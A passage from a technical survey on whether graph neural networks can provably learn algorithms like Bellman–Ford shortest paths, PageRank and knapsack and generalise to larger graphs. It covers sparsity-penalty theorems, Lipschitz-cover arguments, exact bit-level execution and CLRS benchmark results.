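The training set also rules out negative values of r and b. If r is negative, p and q must be negative too. The far node's own message is then always the smallest, so the output cannot vary with the edge weight, even though the correct distance does. If b is negative, the network fails on short distances. For example, with p = q = r = 1, b = −1 and c = 1, the network is correct for distances of 1 or more but outputs 1 for anything shorter. The training set excludes this case because the source node's distance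 must stay 0.

If every output on the eight paths is within ε/20 of the correct value, then on any graph the output lies between (1 − ε)d − ε and (1 + ε)d + ε, where d is the correct result of the step. This bound holds even for distances in the thousands, although no training edge is longer than 16. When Nerem and colleagues trained this small network by gradient descent, without a penalty, its parameters converged to the expected values.

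### Why a larger network needs a penalty

The eight-path argument works because the network has no spare units. A larger network could have an extra unit that switches on only beyond the longest training distance, like the earlier example with a kink at x = 50. Zero error on a finite training set therefore doesn't guarantee that a larger network computes shortest paths.

Nerem and colleagues add a charge η for every nonzero parameter:

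loss = average absolute error over M training nodes + η × number of nonzero weights and biases

M is the total number of nodes reachable from the source across all training graphs. The extra unit needs at least an input weight, a bias and an output weight, so it raises the loss by 3η or more.

The main theorem covers min-aggregation GNNs with L rounds that learn K steps, where L is at least K. Each round has two MLPs with m layers each. One computes the messages, and the other updates the node after the minimum. The theorem requires

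ε < η < 1 / ( 2M(mL + mK + K) )

If the loss is within ε of its minimum, the output at every node of every graph is between 1 − Mε and 1 + Mε times the correct K-step distance. The proof in the 2025 version gives 2Mε instead of Mε, which is still O(ε).

The proof first determines how many parameters a correct network needs:

1. **mL + mK + K nonzero parameters are enough.** In K of the rounds, the message MLP adds a distance and an edge weight, which takes two weights in its first layer and one in each later layer. The update MLPs pass the result along, with one weight per layer in all L rounds. With two rounds and one-layer MLPs, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. All biases are zero.
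2. **The update MLPs need mL of them.** One training graph is a single edge of weight 1, whose nodes should end with the values 0 and 1. If any update MLP outputs a constant, the two nodes become identical, and no later round can separate them. Every layer of every update MLP therefore needs a nonzero weight.
3. **The message MLPs need the other mK + K.** Another training graph has two parallel rows of nodes. Edges of weight 0 run along the rows, and edges of weight 1 cross between them. The source is at the start of one row, so the correct distance after K steps is 0 at the end of that row and 1 at the end of the other. The two end nodes have the same edge weights around them. To separate them, a network needs K rounds that each use both the neighbour's value and the edge weight.
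4. **Solutions near the minimum have exactly this number.** Giving the same output to two nodes that should differ by 1 adds at least 1/M to the loss. The charge for all the necessary parameters is less than 1/(2M), so leaving one out never lowers the loss. Each unnecessary parameter adds η, which is more than ε.

With so few nonzero weights, each node's vector has at most one nonzero entry, and the whole network reduces to

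dₖ(u) = μₖ × min over v in N(u) of ( dₖ₋₁(v) + νₖ w(v,u) )

where the μₖ and νₖ are positive numbers. Written out over all K steps, the output is the smallest value, over all routes of K steps to the node, of

c₀ × starting value + c₁ × first edge weight + … + c_K × last edge weight

Bellman–Ford is the case in which all K + 1 factors equal 1. The remaining training graphs are paths that test these factors one at a time. The first edge takes the weights 0, 1, …, 2K, and one later edge has weight 0 or 2K + 1. For each setting of the later edge, a minimum can select a message from off the path for at most K of the first edge's weights. The two settings together rule out at most 2K of the 2K + 1 weights, so at least one remains for which every minimum selects a message from the path in both settings. Comparing the two outputs at that weight shows how much the later edge contributes. The error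 at each training node is at most Mε, so each factor is within 2Mε of 1.

The result then extends to arbitrary graphs. The network computes every route's length to within a factor of 1 ± 2Mε, so the shortest length it computes is also within that factor of the true one. The argument does not depend on the number of nodes.

Sparsity is the reason a solution near the minimum implements Bellman–Ford rather than just fitting the data well, though it may still rescale distances between rounds. For example, it could store twice the distance after the first round and halve it in the second.

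Because the minimum loss, η(mL + mK + K), is known in advance, a designer can measure a trained network's loss and work out what accuracy is guaranteed. This is why Nerem and colleagues describe a low loss as a certificate. However, with 100 training nodes, guaranteeing accuracy to within 1% requires a loss within 0.00005 of the minimum.

### Training with and without the penalty

Gradient descent cannot minimize a count of nonzero parameters, because the count stays constant until a parameter reaches exactly zero. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced the count with an L1 penalty, the sum of the parameters' absolute values, and used squared error.

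An L1 penalty favours sparse networks when a signal passes through several layers. Suppose two layers must together multiply a number by 1. A single chain with weights 1 and 1 has an L1 penalty of 2. Two parallel chains that each contribute half need four weights of about 0.71, which gives a penalty of 2.83. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 2 in both cases, so it favours neither.

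The main experiment trained a network with two rounds and 64 hidden units to perform two steps of Bellman–Ford. The training set contained the theorem's graphs and eight more short paths that made training converge more easily. The test set had 200 graphs, including cycles of three and four nodes, complete graphs of up to 200 nodes, and random graphs with half of all possible edges. The final average relative error on the test set was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

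The penalized network's weights also approached the predicted pattern. In the first round, the network multiplied both the distance and the edge weight by a. In the second, it multiplied the stored distance by 1/a, which undid the scaling, and the new edge weight by 1.

A simpler experiment isolates the penalty's effect by comparing two one-round networks that learned a single step and reached the same training error, 0.002. The network trained with the penalty had a test error of 0.00008, and the one trained without it had 0.212.

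The accuracy depends on the set-up. *MINAR* (2026) describes a similar two-round network, also trained with an L1 penalty on a few graphs of up to six nodes. The network's training loss was 0.0001, but its test loss was 0.0578, about ten times the test loss in Nerem and colleagues' main experiment.

### How errors compound over repeated steps

A two-step network cannot find a six-edge shortest path in one pass, so Nerem and colleagues ran their trained networks three times, starting each pass from the previous pass's output. They tested the networks on random graphs in which a node had five neighbours on average.

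| Test error | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, one pass | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| No penalty, three passes | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| L1 penalty, one pass | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| L1 penalty, three passes | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

The number of nodes made little difference for a single pass. The unpenalized network also did far better here than on the 200 mixed graphs, possibly because a dense graph has many routes between two nodes, so the shortest one tends to be very short and a small fixed error is a large fraction of its length.

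Repetition made a much bigger difference. Each pass starts with the errors from the previous pass and adds its own. If a single pass is accurate to within a factor of 1 ± δ, the output after n passes can be off by a factor of (1 + δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.35%, the error can reach about 1% after three passes and 42% after 100.

The theorem therefore applies to graphs of any size, but it only guarantees K-step distances. If a graph's shortest paths have many more than K edges, the network needs more passes, and its loss must be closer to the minimum to give the same accuracy.

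Taking a minimum can make the problem worse. If the errors differ from route to route, the smallest candidate is likely to be an underestimate, whereas averaging the candidates would partly cancel the errors. A node with fifty routes of length 10, and errors spread between −2% and 2%, will output about 9.8, and the next pass will start from that value. A network whose loss is near the theorem's minimum largely avoids this underestimation because it stretches or shrinks all routes by nearly the same factor.

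Errors do not always grow in practice. In another of Nerem and colleagues' experiments, an unpenalized two-round network learned a single step, and its error on graphs of 1,000 nodes fell from 0.056 after one pass to 0.007 after three. Language models, though, have shown a weakness on long problems. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that models transfer well to unseen maps but fail on longer shortest-path problems, and they attribute these failures to "recursive instability".

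### A differentiable penalty and K + 1 graphs

Nerem and colleagues prove their theorem for one loss but train with another in their experiments. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) removes this mismatch for shortest paths, as part of a more general framework. Its Theorem 4 uses a weighted L1 penalty, which gradient descent can minimize directly, and needs only K + 1 training graphs.

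Each of these graphs is a path with K edges. Either the source's starting value or one of the edge lengths is a large number x, and the others are all 0. The correct distance at the far end is therefore x, and each path tests one of the factors c₀, …, c_K. The penalty counts each network weight once for every factor it affects. With K = 2, a weight in the last update MLP affects all three factors and counts three times, while the weight applied to the second edge's length counts once.

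Training then sets two pressures against each other. The penalty favours smaller weights, and the error on the paths favours factors of 1. If a factor c is the product of l weights, the smallest possible penalty for it is

η × l × c^(1/l)

which changes at a rate of η per unit of c near c = 1. With N training nodes, the absolute error adds x|c − 1|/N, which changes at a rate of x/N. The theorem requires x/N to be much larger than η, so reducing c below 1 costs more in error than it saves in penalty. The minimum is exactly at c = 1. With squared error it would be slightly lower, because squared error is almost flat near zero.

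If the loss is within ε ≤ ½ of its minimum, the network's error on any K-step distance d is at most ε(d + 1).

This result covers fewer networks than Nerem and colleagues' theorem. The network must have exactly K rounds, and each message must be a single number when the network takes the minimum. The second condition excludes some networks that fit the training paths but compute wrong distances on other graphs. For K = 1, a network could send two numbers for each route with distance d and edge weight w, ¾d + 1¼w and 1¼d + ¾w, take their minimums separately and average the results. With only one route, the average is exactly d + w. But if a node has one route with d = 1 and w = 3 and another with d = 3 and w = 1, both minimums are 3.5, so the output is 3.5 instead of 4.

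The required constants also grow extremely fast. The theorem needs η ≥ 2K exp(m(K² + 3K)) and x ≥ 4mKNη. For one-layer MLPs trained only on the K + 1 paths, this gives:

| Steps K | Smallest η | Smallest x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 874 |
| 2 | 88,000 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 394 million | 19 billion |

For K = 2, the minimum loss is about 880,000, and with ε = 0.01, the loss must come within 0.01 of that minimum. Standard 32-bit numbers of that size are about 0.06 apart, so rounding in ordinary training would hide a difference of 0.01. Wittig and colleagues outline ways to avoid these constants.

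Their comparison of penalties used η = 0.1, far below what the theorem requires, but the results were still good. On graphs of 1,024 nodes, the average test error over three runs was 0.0033 with the weighted penalty, 0.0056 with a plain L1 penalty and 0.037 with L2. The L2 error also varied widely between runs. With the weighted penalty, the error was almost the same at 64 nodes as at 1,024.

### Limits of the guarantees

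Both theorems require the training set to include particular graphs, which were designed by people who already knew the Bellman–Ford algorithm. Someone who has only real maps must add these graphs before either theorem applies. Including ordinary graphs also weakens Nerem and colleagues' guarantee. If the ordinary graphs raise the number of training nodes from 100 to 10,000, the loss must be 100 times closer to its minimum to guarantee the same accuracy.

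The designer also supplies the minimum, the only nonlinear step in the algorithm. In the six-parameter example, training has to find where the six nonzero weights belong and give them suitable values. The theorems show that a few small graphs can determine this linear part, but they do not cover a network that has to learn the minimum itself.

Neither proof shows that gradient descent reaches the required loss, and Wittig and colleagues leave this to future work. The evidence that gradient descent can reach it comes from experiments with at most three steps per pass. Nerem and colleagues report that their penalized networks met their theorem's condition, so a certificate is possible at that scale. L1 training usually leaves many weights close to but not exactly zero, and each of these adds the full penalty η to the theorem's loss. To use the certificate, a designer may have to set these weights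 to zero and measure the loss again. A network that still misses the condition may be accurate on large graphs, but the theorem does not bound its error.

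## Which algorithms graph neural networks provably learn at every size

The shortest-path theorems depend on training graphs designed for one algorithm. Wittig and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers many algorithms, provided that all node features and edge weights stay within fixed ranges. It relies on the fact that a network accurate on one input must be nearly accurate on a nearby input if neither the correct answer nor the network's output can change quickly between them.

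### Distances, covers and Lipschitz bounds

In this theorem, an input x is a graph with one node picked out, and the output is a number for that node. The proof needs a distance d(x, x′) between inputs. Two different inputs may be at distance 0, because a GNN cannot tell some of them apart. An r-cover is a set of inputs such that every possible input lies within distance r of at least one of them. A function f is Lipschitz with constant B if, for every pair of inputs,

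|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B × d(x, x′)

A trained network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, but its weights give an upper bound, which Wittig and colleagues call a certificate. If the two layers of an MLP stretch distances by factors of at most 2 and 3, for example, the certificate is 6. Training minimizes

loss = average absolute error + η × max(0, B_f − B_g)

where B_f is the certificate of the network f, and B_g is a Lipschitz constant of the target function g. The penalty is zero unless the certificate exceeds the target's constant.

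In Theorem 2, the N training inputs form an r-cover. Take any input x, and let xᵢ be a training input within distance r of it. Then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| + |g(xᵢ) − g(x)|

The first term is at most B_f × r, and a low loss prevents B_f from rising far above B_g. The second term is the error on a training input, which is at most N times the loss. The third is at most B_g × r. For ε below 1, the error is below ε on every input if r = ε/(6(1 + B_g)) and the loss is below both ε/(3N) and εη/(6(1 + B_g)).

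The theorem also assumes that the chosen type of network can approximate g as closely as desired while keeping its certificate at or below B_g. This assumption is easy to satisfy if some network computes g exactly. Otherwise, it is hard to establish for ordinary MLPs, and Wittig and colleagues suggest architectures with built-in Lipschitz limits.

### Why a finite cover can include graphs of every size

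The argument is useful only if a finite set of training graphs can cover graphs of all sizes. Theorem 3 proves that it can for GNNs that run a fixed number of rounds and aggregate by mean, by maximum or minimum, or by normalized sum, which divides the sum by the number of nodes in the whole graph.

After K rounds, a node's vector depends only on its computation tree (the node, its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on to depth K). With max- or min-aggregation, repeated messages make no difference, so a node with 1,000 neighbours of three kinds gets the same result as a node with one neighbour of each kind. The distance between two sets of neighbours is then the largest distance from any member of one set to the closest member of the other.

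With mean aggregation, only the proportions of each kind of neighbour matter, so a node with 600 neighbours of one kind and 400 of another is equivalent to a node with three of the first and two of the second. The distance measures how much one node's distribution of neighbours would have to shift to match another's.

Size generalization then becomes a form of interpolation. A large test graph lies outside the training support, but each of its nodes has a computation tree close to one that the network handled in training. The modules don't have to be linear, because their behavior far from the training data doesn't matter. For example, Wittig and colleagues include the widest-path problem, whose module has to take the minimum of two widths and so violates linear algorithmic alignment.

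The theorem holds only within the fixed ranges, so it no longer applies if every edge weight in the test graph is ten times larger than in training. The number of rounds, K, is also fixed, so for shortest paths the guarantee covers only K-step distances. With edge weights of at most w, no finite K-step distance exceeds Kw, so fixing K also lets one number above Kw represent infinity in graphs of every size.

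A finite cover can still be too large to train on. For one step of Bellman–Ford with starting values between 0 and 1 and edge weights between 1 and 2, increments of 0.1 give 11 × 11 = 121 kinds of neighbour and 2¹²¹ − 1 non-empty sets of them. Any two of these sets are at least 0.1 apart. Even with B_g = 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.5 requires r = 0.5/12, or about 0.04. Each training input then covers at most one set, so the theorem requires more than 10³⁶ training graphs and a loss below 10⁻³⁷.

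These figures come from the generality of the argument. Wittig and colleagues' specialized shortest-path theorem needs only two training graphs for the same single step. They acknowledge that Theorem 2 gives no practical way to find a cover and leave methods based on random sampling to future work.

### PageRank and the knapsack problem

PageRank scores a web page according to the scores of the pages linked to it. Wittig and colleagues use a version for weighted graphs in which every node starts with a score of 1 and then repeats the update

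rₜ(u) = (1 − ξ) + ξ × (weighted average of rₜ₋₁(v) over v in N(u))

The damping factor ξ is between 0 and 1. A GNN with mean-aggregation can carry out this update exactly, with one round per step. However, the example is trivial as written because no score ever changes. The average of a set of ones is 1, and (1 − ξ) + ξ = 1.

The example becomes informative if each node u has its own base score s(u) between 0 and 1, and s(u) multiplies the term (1 − ξ). Suppose every score is within e of its final value at some step. Averaging cannot increase the largest error, and the factor ξ shrinks it, so after the next step every score is within ξe. The scores start within 1 of their final values, so after K steps the largest error is at most ξᴷ. With ξ = 0.85, 29 steps bring it below 0.01 in a graph of any size.

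A network with a fixed number of rounds can therefore approximate the algorithm's final result, as in Wang and colleagues' diffusion process, but for shortest paths it is limited to K steps.

In the original PageRank, by contrast, each page divides its score among the pages it links to, and the receiving page adds up these shares. If the average score is 1, the centre of a star scores about 46 with 100 outer nodes and 460 with 1,000. The centre's score keeps growing as outer nodes are added, so no fixed range contains it for every star, and Theorem 2 cannot cover it.

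The second example is the knapsack problem, which is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Wittig and colleagues convert it into a shortest-path problem. Node (i, j) in the graph represents having considered the first i items and chosen ones that weigh j in total. An edge of length 0 represents skipping the next item, and an edge whose length is minus the item's value represents taking it, so the shortest path gives the most valuable selection.

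With three items, this graph has 405 nodes for a weight limit of 100, and about four million for a limit of one million. Both cases take four steps, one per item plus one to pick the best end point. The guarantee therefore covers any weight limit, but only a bounded number of items. The formal version of Theorem 3 assumes undirected graphs with positive edge weights, so this directed graph with negative weights needs a small extension of the proof.

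The designer also has to build the graph of partial totals. This graph contains most of the algorithm, and the GNN that failed at subset sum did not have it.

### What no choice of weights can compute

A network cannot learn a task if it must give the same output to two inputs whose correct answers differ. The one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test identifies many such pairs. It starts by giving every node the same colour. In each round, it gives each node a new colour that depends on the node's old colour, its neighbours' colours and the weights of the edges to them. If two nodes have the same colour in every round, every standard GNN gives them the same vector, whatever its parameters, width or number of rounds.

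Wittig and colleagues apply this to a graph of six nodes. Nodes a, b and p form one triangle, and c, d and q form another. The edges a–b and c–d have weight 3, the other sides of the triangles have weight 1, and an edge of weight 5 joins p to q. The shortest path from a to b goes through p and has length 2, while the shortest path from a to c has length 1 + 5 + 1 = 7. But b and c have identical surroundings, so if nothing marks a as the source, the network computes the same distance for both and is wrong by at least 2.5 for one of them.

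This is the shortest-path part of Proposition 5, and it matters little in practice. A network without a marked source has no information about where the route begins. The networks in the previous sections mark the source by starting it at 0 and the other nodes at a large number, so the limit doesn't apply to them. In Wittig and colleagues' experiments on one type of random graph, the average test error at 64 nodes was 0.9725 without a marked source and 0.0035 with one. At 1,024 nodes, the errors were 0.9948 and 0.0030.

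The result for minimum spanning trees is more serious. A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the smallest total weight that connects all the nodes. In the six-node graph, it consists of four edges of weight 1 and the edge of weight 5, for a total of 9. Replacing the edges b–p and c–q with b–q and c–p, also of weight 1, leaves every node with the same kinds of surroundings, so a standard GNN gives both graphs the same output. But the edge a–b, of weight 3, now connects the two groups, and the total falls to 7.

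Marking one node is not always enough to solve this problem. Wittig and colleagues construct two 14-node graphs whose spanning trees have total weights of 39 and 31. Each graph contains two copies of a six-node design, and each copy has a hub joined to all six of its nodes. Marking the node they chose would distinguish the graphs, because two of its neighbours other than the hub are joined to each other in only one graph. The example works if a hub is marked instead, because a hub is joined to every node in its copy.

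A more powerful network marks each node in turn and combines the results. It can then count the separate groups of nodes connected by edges below a given weight, and these counts determine the total weight of the minimum spanning tree. In the original six-node graph, the edges of weight 1 leave two groups, and adding the edges of weight 3 still leaves two, so the tree must include the edge of weight 5.

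Wittig and colleagues prove that such networks can approximate the cost when the number of nodes is fixed, but this result gives no guarantee for larger graphs. Their abstract lists spanning trees among the problems the framework covers.

### Answers that grow with the graph

A plain sum can count a node's neighbours exactly, but Lemma 6 shows that the conditions of Theorem 2 rule this out if degrees are unlimited. If a finite r-cover existed and a node's degree were a Lipschitz function with constant B, every degree would be within B × r of one of finitely many numbers, so there would be a largest possible degree. But every node in a complete graph of n nodes has degree n − 1, which has no upper limit as n grows.

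The same reasoning rules out any target that grows without limit, such as the total weight of a spanning tree or the distance along a chain that keeps getting longer.

Lemma 6 shows only that such targets fail one sufficient condition for learnability, and Wittig and colleagues describe them as "(possibly) not learnable". Reading the lemma as proof that they are unlearnable would contradict Xu and colleagues' theorem about the maximum degree, which also grows without limit. Xu and colleagues' network stays accurate as the values grow because its steps are linear, whereas Wittig and colleagues' framework allows curved steps because the values stay within the training range.

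### Exact execution from single instructions

The results so far bound a network's error but do not remove it. Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues prove that some GNNs can learn to run algorithms without error by working with bits instead of real numbers (*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, 2026).

Their main theorem concerns the LOCAL model, a standard description of distributed computing. Each node is a computer that receives messages from its neighbours in every round, carries out some computation and sends a new message. The theorem covers any algorithm of this kind, provided that the number of neighbours, the size of the messages and the memory of each node have fixed limits. The method works as follows:

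1. Each node stores a string of bits, one part for its own calculations and one for messages.
2. Each training example is a single instruction, which specifies what to write when certain bits have a certain pattern. The training data contain no graphs.
3. Many MLPs with different random starting weights train on the same instructions, and the GNN uses the average of their outputs.
4. A threshold converts each average to 1 if it is at least zero, and to 0 otherwise.
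5. The aggregation adds up the message bits from neighbouring nodes. Each node writes only in a slot that no other node within two edges uses, so messages never overlap. If D is the largest number of neighbours, D² + 1 slots are enough.

The threshold stops errors from building up, as they can in networks that work with real numbers. If a bit should be 1 and the average is 0.4 or 1.7, the next step still starts from exactly 1.

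The proof uses the NTK regime to show that the averages have the right sign with high probability. Each node's state is one of a finite number of bit strings, however large the graph is, so the proof doesn't depend on the modules extrapolating linearly. The training set can be much smaller than the number of possible states because each instruction concerns only one block of bits. For Bellman–Ford with l-bit numbers, the number of instructions grows in proportion to l × D².

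Some of these algorithms still have a size limit. Bellman–Ford, breadth-first search and depth-first search need a unique identifier for every node, so l bits allow at most 2ˡ − 1 nodes, or 65,535 with 16 bits. Path lengths in Bellman–Ford have the same limit. Message flooding, in which nodes pass on a message until all of them have it, needs no identifiers, so it works on graphs of any size if their degree is bounded.

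Exactness also takes far more computation, because each arithmetic operation becomes a series of steps on single bits. For Bellman–Ford on n nodes, the number of rounds is of order

n² × (lD + lδ + D²δ)

where δ is the largest number of edges between two nodes by the most direct route. For 100 nodes with D = 3, l = 7 and δ = 10, this is about 1.8 million, up to a constant factor. The ordinary algorithm needs at most 99 steps.

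The number of MLPs required is another obstacle. For message flooding, the number estimated to be enough for correct execution was in the thousands even when the message length or the largest degree was below 10. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues therefore ran learning experiments only on flooding. Accuracy on all seven-node trees reached 100% with far fewer MLPs than the theoretical estimate.

A further experiment replaced the ensemble with the exact prediction for infinitely wide networks. The task was to deliver a three-bit message to one node in complete graphs of 3 to 15 nodes. The full design stayed accurate at every size, but accuracy fell on larger graphs when the threshold came after aggregation. In that case, negative outputs from some neighbours can cancel a positive bit from another.

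### A heat-flow rule learned from pairs of cells

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2025), in *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks*, extend Nerem and colleagues' approach from shortest paths to physics. Their target is a standard method for simulating heat, which divides a surface into cells and updates the temperature T of each cell P in small time steps:

new T(P) = T(P) + Δt × S(P) + (Δt / V(P)) × sum over neighbours N of α × (A/d) × (T(N) − T(P))

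Δt is the time step, S is a heat source, V is the cell's area, α is a property of the material, A is the length of the side the two cells share, and d is the distance between their centres. The heat flows from different neighbours add up, so a network with sum-aggregation can learn the rule from meshes of just two cells.

Garnier and colleagues prove that if a simple network's error is below ε on every training pair, its error on any mesh is below

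ε × (4 + 4/Δt + m)

where m is the largest number of neighbours a cell can have. For triangular cells and Δt = 0.01, the bound is 407ε. Short time steps weaken it because the heat flow then has less effect on the training temperatures. The proof gives the network each flow α × (A/d) × (T(N) − T(P)) as a ready-made edge feature, so the modules only have to learn to add.

A second theorem covers deeper networks and adds a penalty of η to the loss for each nonzero parameter. As written, it requires a total loss below η, which is possible only if every parameter is zero. The condition makes sense if it refers to how far the loss is above its minimum, as in Nerem and colleagues' theorem.

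In an experiment with 100 training pairs, a network with an L1 penalty and one without it both fitted the data almost perfectly. Only the one with the penalty remained accurate on meshes of about 300 cells and over 50 time steps.

Garnier and colleagues then gave a network the raw temperatures, lengths and distances, and searched for simple formulas that matched its trained modules. They report recovering the exact rule, including the factor A/d. But all the triangles in the training set they describe were identical, so A and d never varied. Such data cannot show how the flow depends on either one, so the source of this factor is unexplained.

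### What each guarantee assumes

| Result | Training data | Labels | Training process | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittig and colleagues, Theorem 2 | A cover of all allowed inputs | Final answers | Assumes a low loss | Any size, with fixed ranges and number of rounds |
| Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues | Single instructions | Output bits of each instruction | Proved for infinitely wide MLPs | Bounded degree and memory |
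| Garnier and colleagues | Pairs of cells | Temperatures after one time step | Assumes a low loss | Any mesh, for one time step |

Like the shortest-path theorems, the two results that assume a low loss don't show that gradient descent will achieve it. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues' proof does predict the outcome of training, but only for infinitely wide networks.

The three results also differ in how much of the algorithm the training data contain. The training set in Theorem 2 contains only final answers, and as a result may have to be enormous. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues need few examples because a person has already written the algorithm as a list of instructions. The training data of Garnier and colleagues fall in between, because the entire rule the network has to learn is a single time step. They also report that a network learned the same rule without being given any correct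 temperatures, using a loss that measured only how far its predictions violated the heat equation.

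## Experiments and benchmarks on larger and unfamiliar graphs

Most of the guarantees so far assume a low loss, special training data or infinitely wide networks. Experiments can show what ordinary training does without these conditions. Some change one part of a network or its training data and keep everything else fixed, so that any difference in error has a known cause. Others compare complete systems on a shared set of tasks, which measures progress but makes its causes hard to separate.

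### Changing one part of the network

In their 2020 paper, Xu and colleagues tested linear algorithmic alignment on three tasks. For each, they compared two versions of a GNN, one of which left only linear steps for the modules to learn.

| Task | Not aligned | Aligned | Training inputs | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | Sum readout | Max readout | 20–30 nodes | 50–100 nodes |
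| Shortest path | Sum-aggregation | Min-aggregation | 20–40 nodes, edge weights 1–5 | 50–70 nodes, edge weights 1–5 or 1–10 |
| Motion under gravity | Edge features set to zero | Edge features with the pull calculated in advance | Three bodies at least 30 m apart | Bodies 1–20 m apart, or masses twice as large |

In all three tasks, the aligned version had a much lower percentage error outside the training range, while the difference was smaller inside it. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, because an MLP can fit a curved function closely wherever it has data. A network that was worse at learning in general would have done about equally badly inside and outside the range.

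The shortest-path experiment also separates graph size from the number of steps, which Veličković and colleagues had varied together. Xu and colleagues chose sources and targets whose shortest path had at most three edges, so three rounds were enough for every graph. Distances could reach 15 in training and 30 in the harder test. (The main text of the paper describes the weaker network as having a sum readout. According to the appendix, both networks had a min readout and only the aggregation differed.)

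The gravity test was hard even for the aligned version. Two bodies 1 m apart attract each other 900 times as strongly as the same bodies 30 m apart, so the precomputed feature also went far beyond its training range, although the step the network still had to learn was linear.

The maximum-degree comparison is harder to interpret because some of the sum-readout version's error comes from a lack of capacity, even inside the training range. With identical node features, this version can use only the number of edges, and its last MLP had a single layer, which makes it a linear function.

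Veličković and colleagues' 2019 results on shortest paths show the same pattern. Averaging the messages instead of taking their maximum reduced accuracy only slightly on graphs of 20 nodes, but by about half on graphs of 100 nodes.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) makes an even tighter comparison by changing only the operation and keeping the trained weights. Mohsenvand trained networks to find the highest-priority item in sets of 5 to 16 items. The network compares each item with its rivals and counts how many rank higher, so the right item has a count of zero. A version trained with a smoothed count was right on only 42% of sets with 4,096 items. With an exact count and no further training, the same weights were right on at least 99.96%. The network had therefore learned the correct comparison, and the smoothing caused the errors on large sets.

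However, an exact operation is not always enough. Another network in the same experiments gave each item a learned score and favoured the highest one. It was right on 17.6% of sets with 4,096 items, and taking an exact maximum of the scores raised this only to 36.3%. The scores had small errors of about 2 to 6 thousandths of the priority range, depending on the type of item. The top two priorities are rarely that close among 16 items but usually are among thousands, so a larger input can require finer distinctions than training did.

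### Changing the training graphs

Xu and colleagues also varied the training graphs while keeping the aligned networks the same. They always tested on random graphs with a wide range of densities.

On the maximum degree task, the networks extrapolated well after training on trees, complete graphs, dense random graphs or a mixture of random graphs. Errors were higher after training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node has four neighbours. Adding three random numbers to each node as irrelevant features did not change this pattern, even when the test numbers covered twice the training range.

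Theorem 3 does not cover complete graphs, although Xu and colleagues present these results as confirming it. All nodes of a complete graph have the same degree, so the rule "return the minimum degree" fits every training example, just as it does for cycles. A likelier explanation for the difference is that the network can fit cycles and ladders by outputting a constant, since the correct answer is always 2 for cycles and always 3 for ladders. For complete graphs of 20 to 30 nodes, the answer varies from 19 to 29, so the network has to use the graph.

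Xu and colleagues trained networks on shortest-path problems using random graphs in which each pair of nodes had an edge with probability p, and varied p from 0.05 to 1. Test error was low for intermediate values of p and high at both ends of the range. They suggest that networks trained at either extreme learn degenerate solutions.

Simple calculations suggest that trees and complete graphs are poor training data for shortest-path problems. A tree has only one direct route between any two nodes, so a network can fit the training data without learning to compare routes. A complete graph has so many routes that nearly all distances are short. With 30 nodes and edge weights between 1 and 5, fewer than 1% of distances exceed 4, so the training data contain very few examples of longer ones.

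Complete graphs are good training data for learning the maximum degree but bad for learning shortest paths, so the diversity of training graphs can only be measured relative to a task.

### New degree patterns in larger graphs

A larger graph can also contain kinds of nodes that are absent from smaller ones. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai et al., 2021) analyses this problem, classifying nodes by their computation trees. For one round of message passing on nodes without distinguishing features, a node's computation tree depends only on its degree.

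With a fixed edge probability, nodes in larger random graphs tend to have more neighbours. If the probability is ½, a node in a graph of 30 nodes has about 15 neighbours on average and at most 29. In a graph of 75 nodes, about 96% of nodes have more than 29. A GNN with sum-aggregation that was trained on 30-node graphs therefore adds up more messages at almost every node of the larger graph than it ever did in training, and its later modules receive inputs from outside their training range.

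Training does not determine what a GNN's modules output on new patterns. Jegelka reports a theorem by Yehudai and colleagues that uses this freedom to construct GNNs that fail on such patterns. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds these GNNs, but it does mean that accuracy on small graphs cannot be used as evidence of accuracy on large ones.

If the edge probability is inversely proportional to the number of nodes, the average degree stays the same as graphs grow, and most nodes in a large graph have surroundings like those in a small one, so size alone is not the obstacle. The choice of aggregation matters too. The minimum of 37 familiar messages lies in the same range as the minimum of 15, but the sums lie in different ranges. A network with min-aggregation can therefore process nodes with many new degrees without giving its modules unfamiliar inputs.

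### The CLRS benchmark

In 2022, Veličković and colleagues introduced CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The algorithms cover sorting, searching, string matching, geometry and many graph problems, and the benchmark represents every input as a graph. Networks usually train on inputs of up to 16 items and are tested on inputs of 64. The score is the share of correct individual outputs, such as the previous node on each shortest path.

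The benchmark also supplies hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate states, such as the distances after each step of Bellman–Ford. Most early systems used hints as extra training targets. They resemble the intermediate labels in the 2019 theorem on algorithmic alignment.

The first networks learned the tasks but did not extrapolate. A standard GNN averaged 96.6% on new inputs of the training size. In Dudzik and Veličković's experiments from the same year, GNNs without their new design averaged about 35% on inputs from outside the training distribution. Later systems closed most of this gap. In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) give test scores for their own network and several earlier ones, which yield these averages for each family of algorithms:

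| Family (number of algorithms) | Triplet-GMPNN, 2022 | RANR, 2024 | FloydNet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (4) | 75.6% | 94.1% | 100.0% |
| Searching (3) | 58.8% | 82.9% | 91.6% |
| Divide and conquer (1) | 76.4% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| Greedy (2) | 91.2% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| Dynamic programming (3) | 82.0% | 42.7% | 90.0% |
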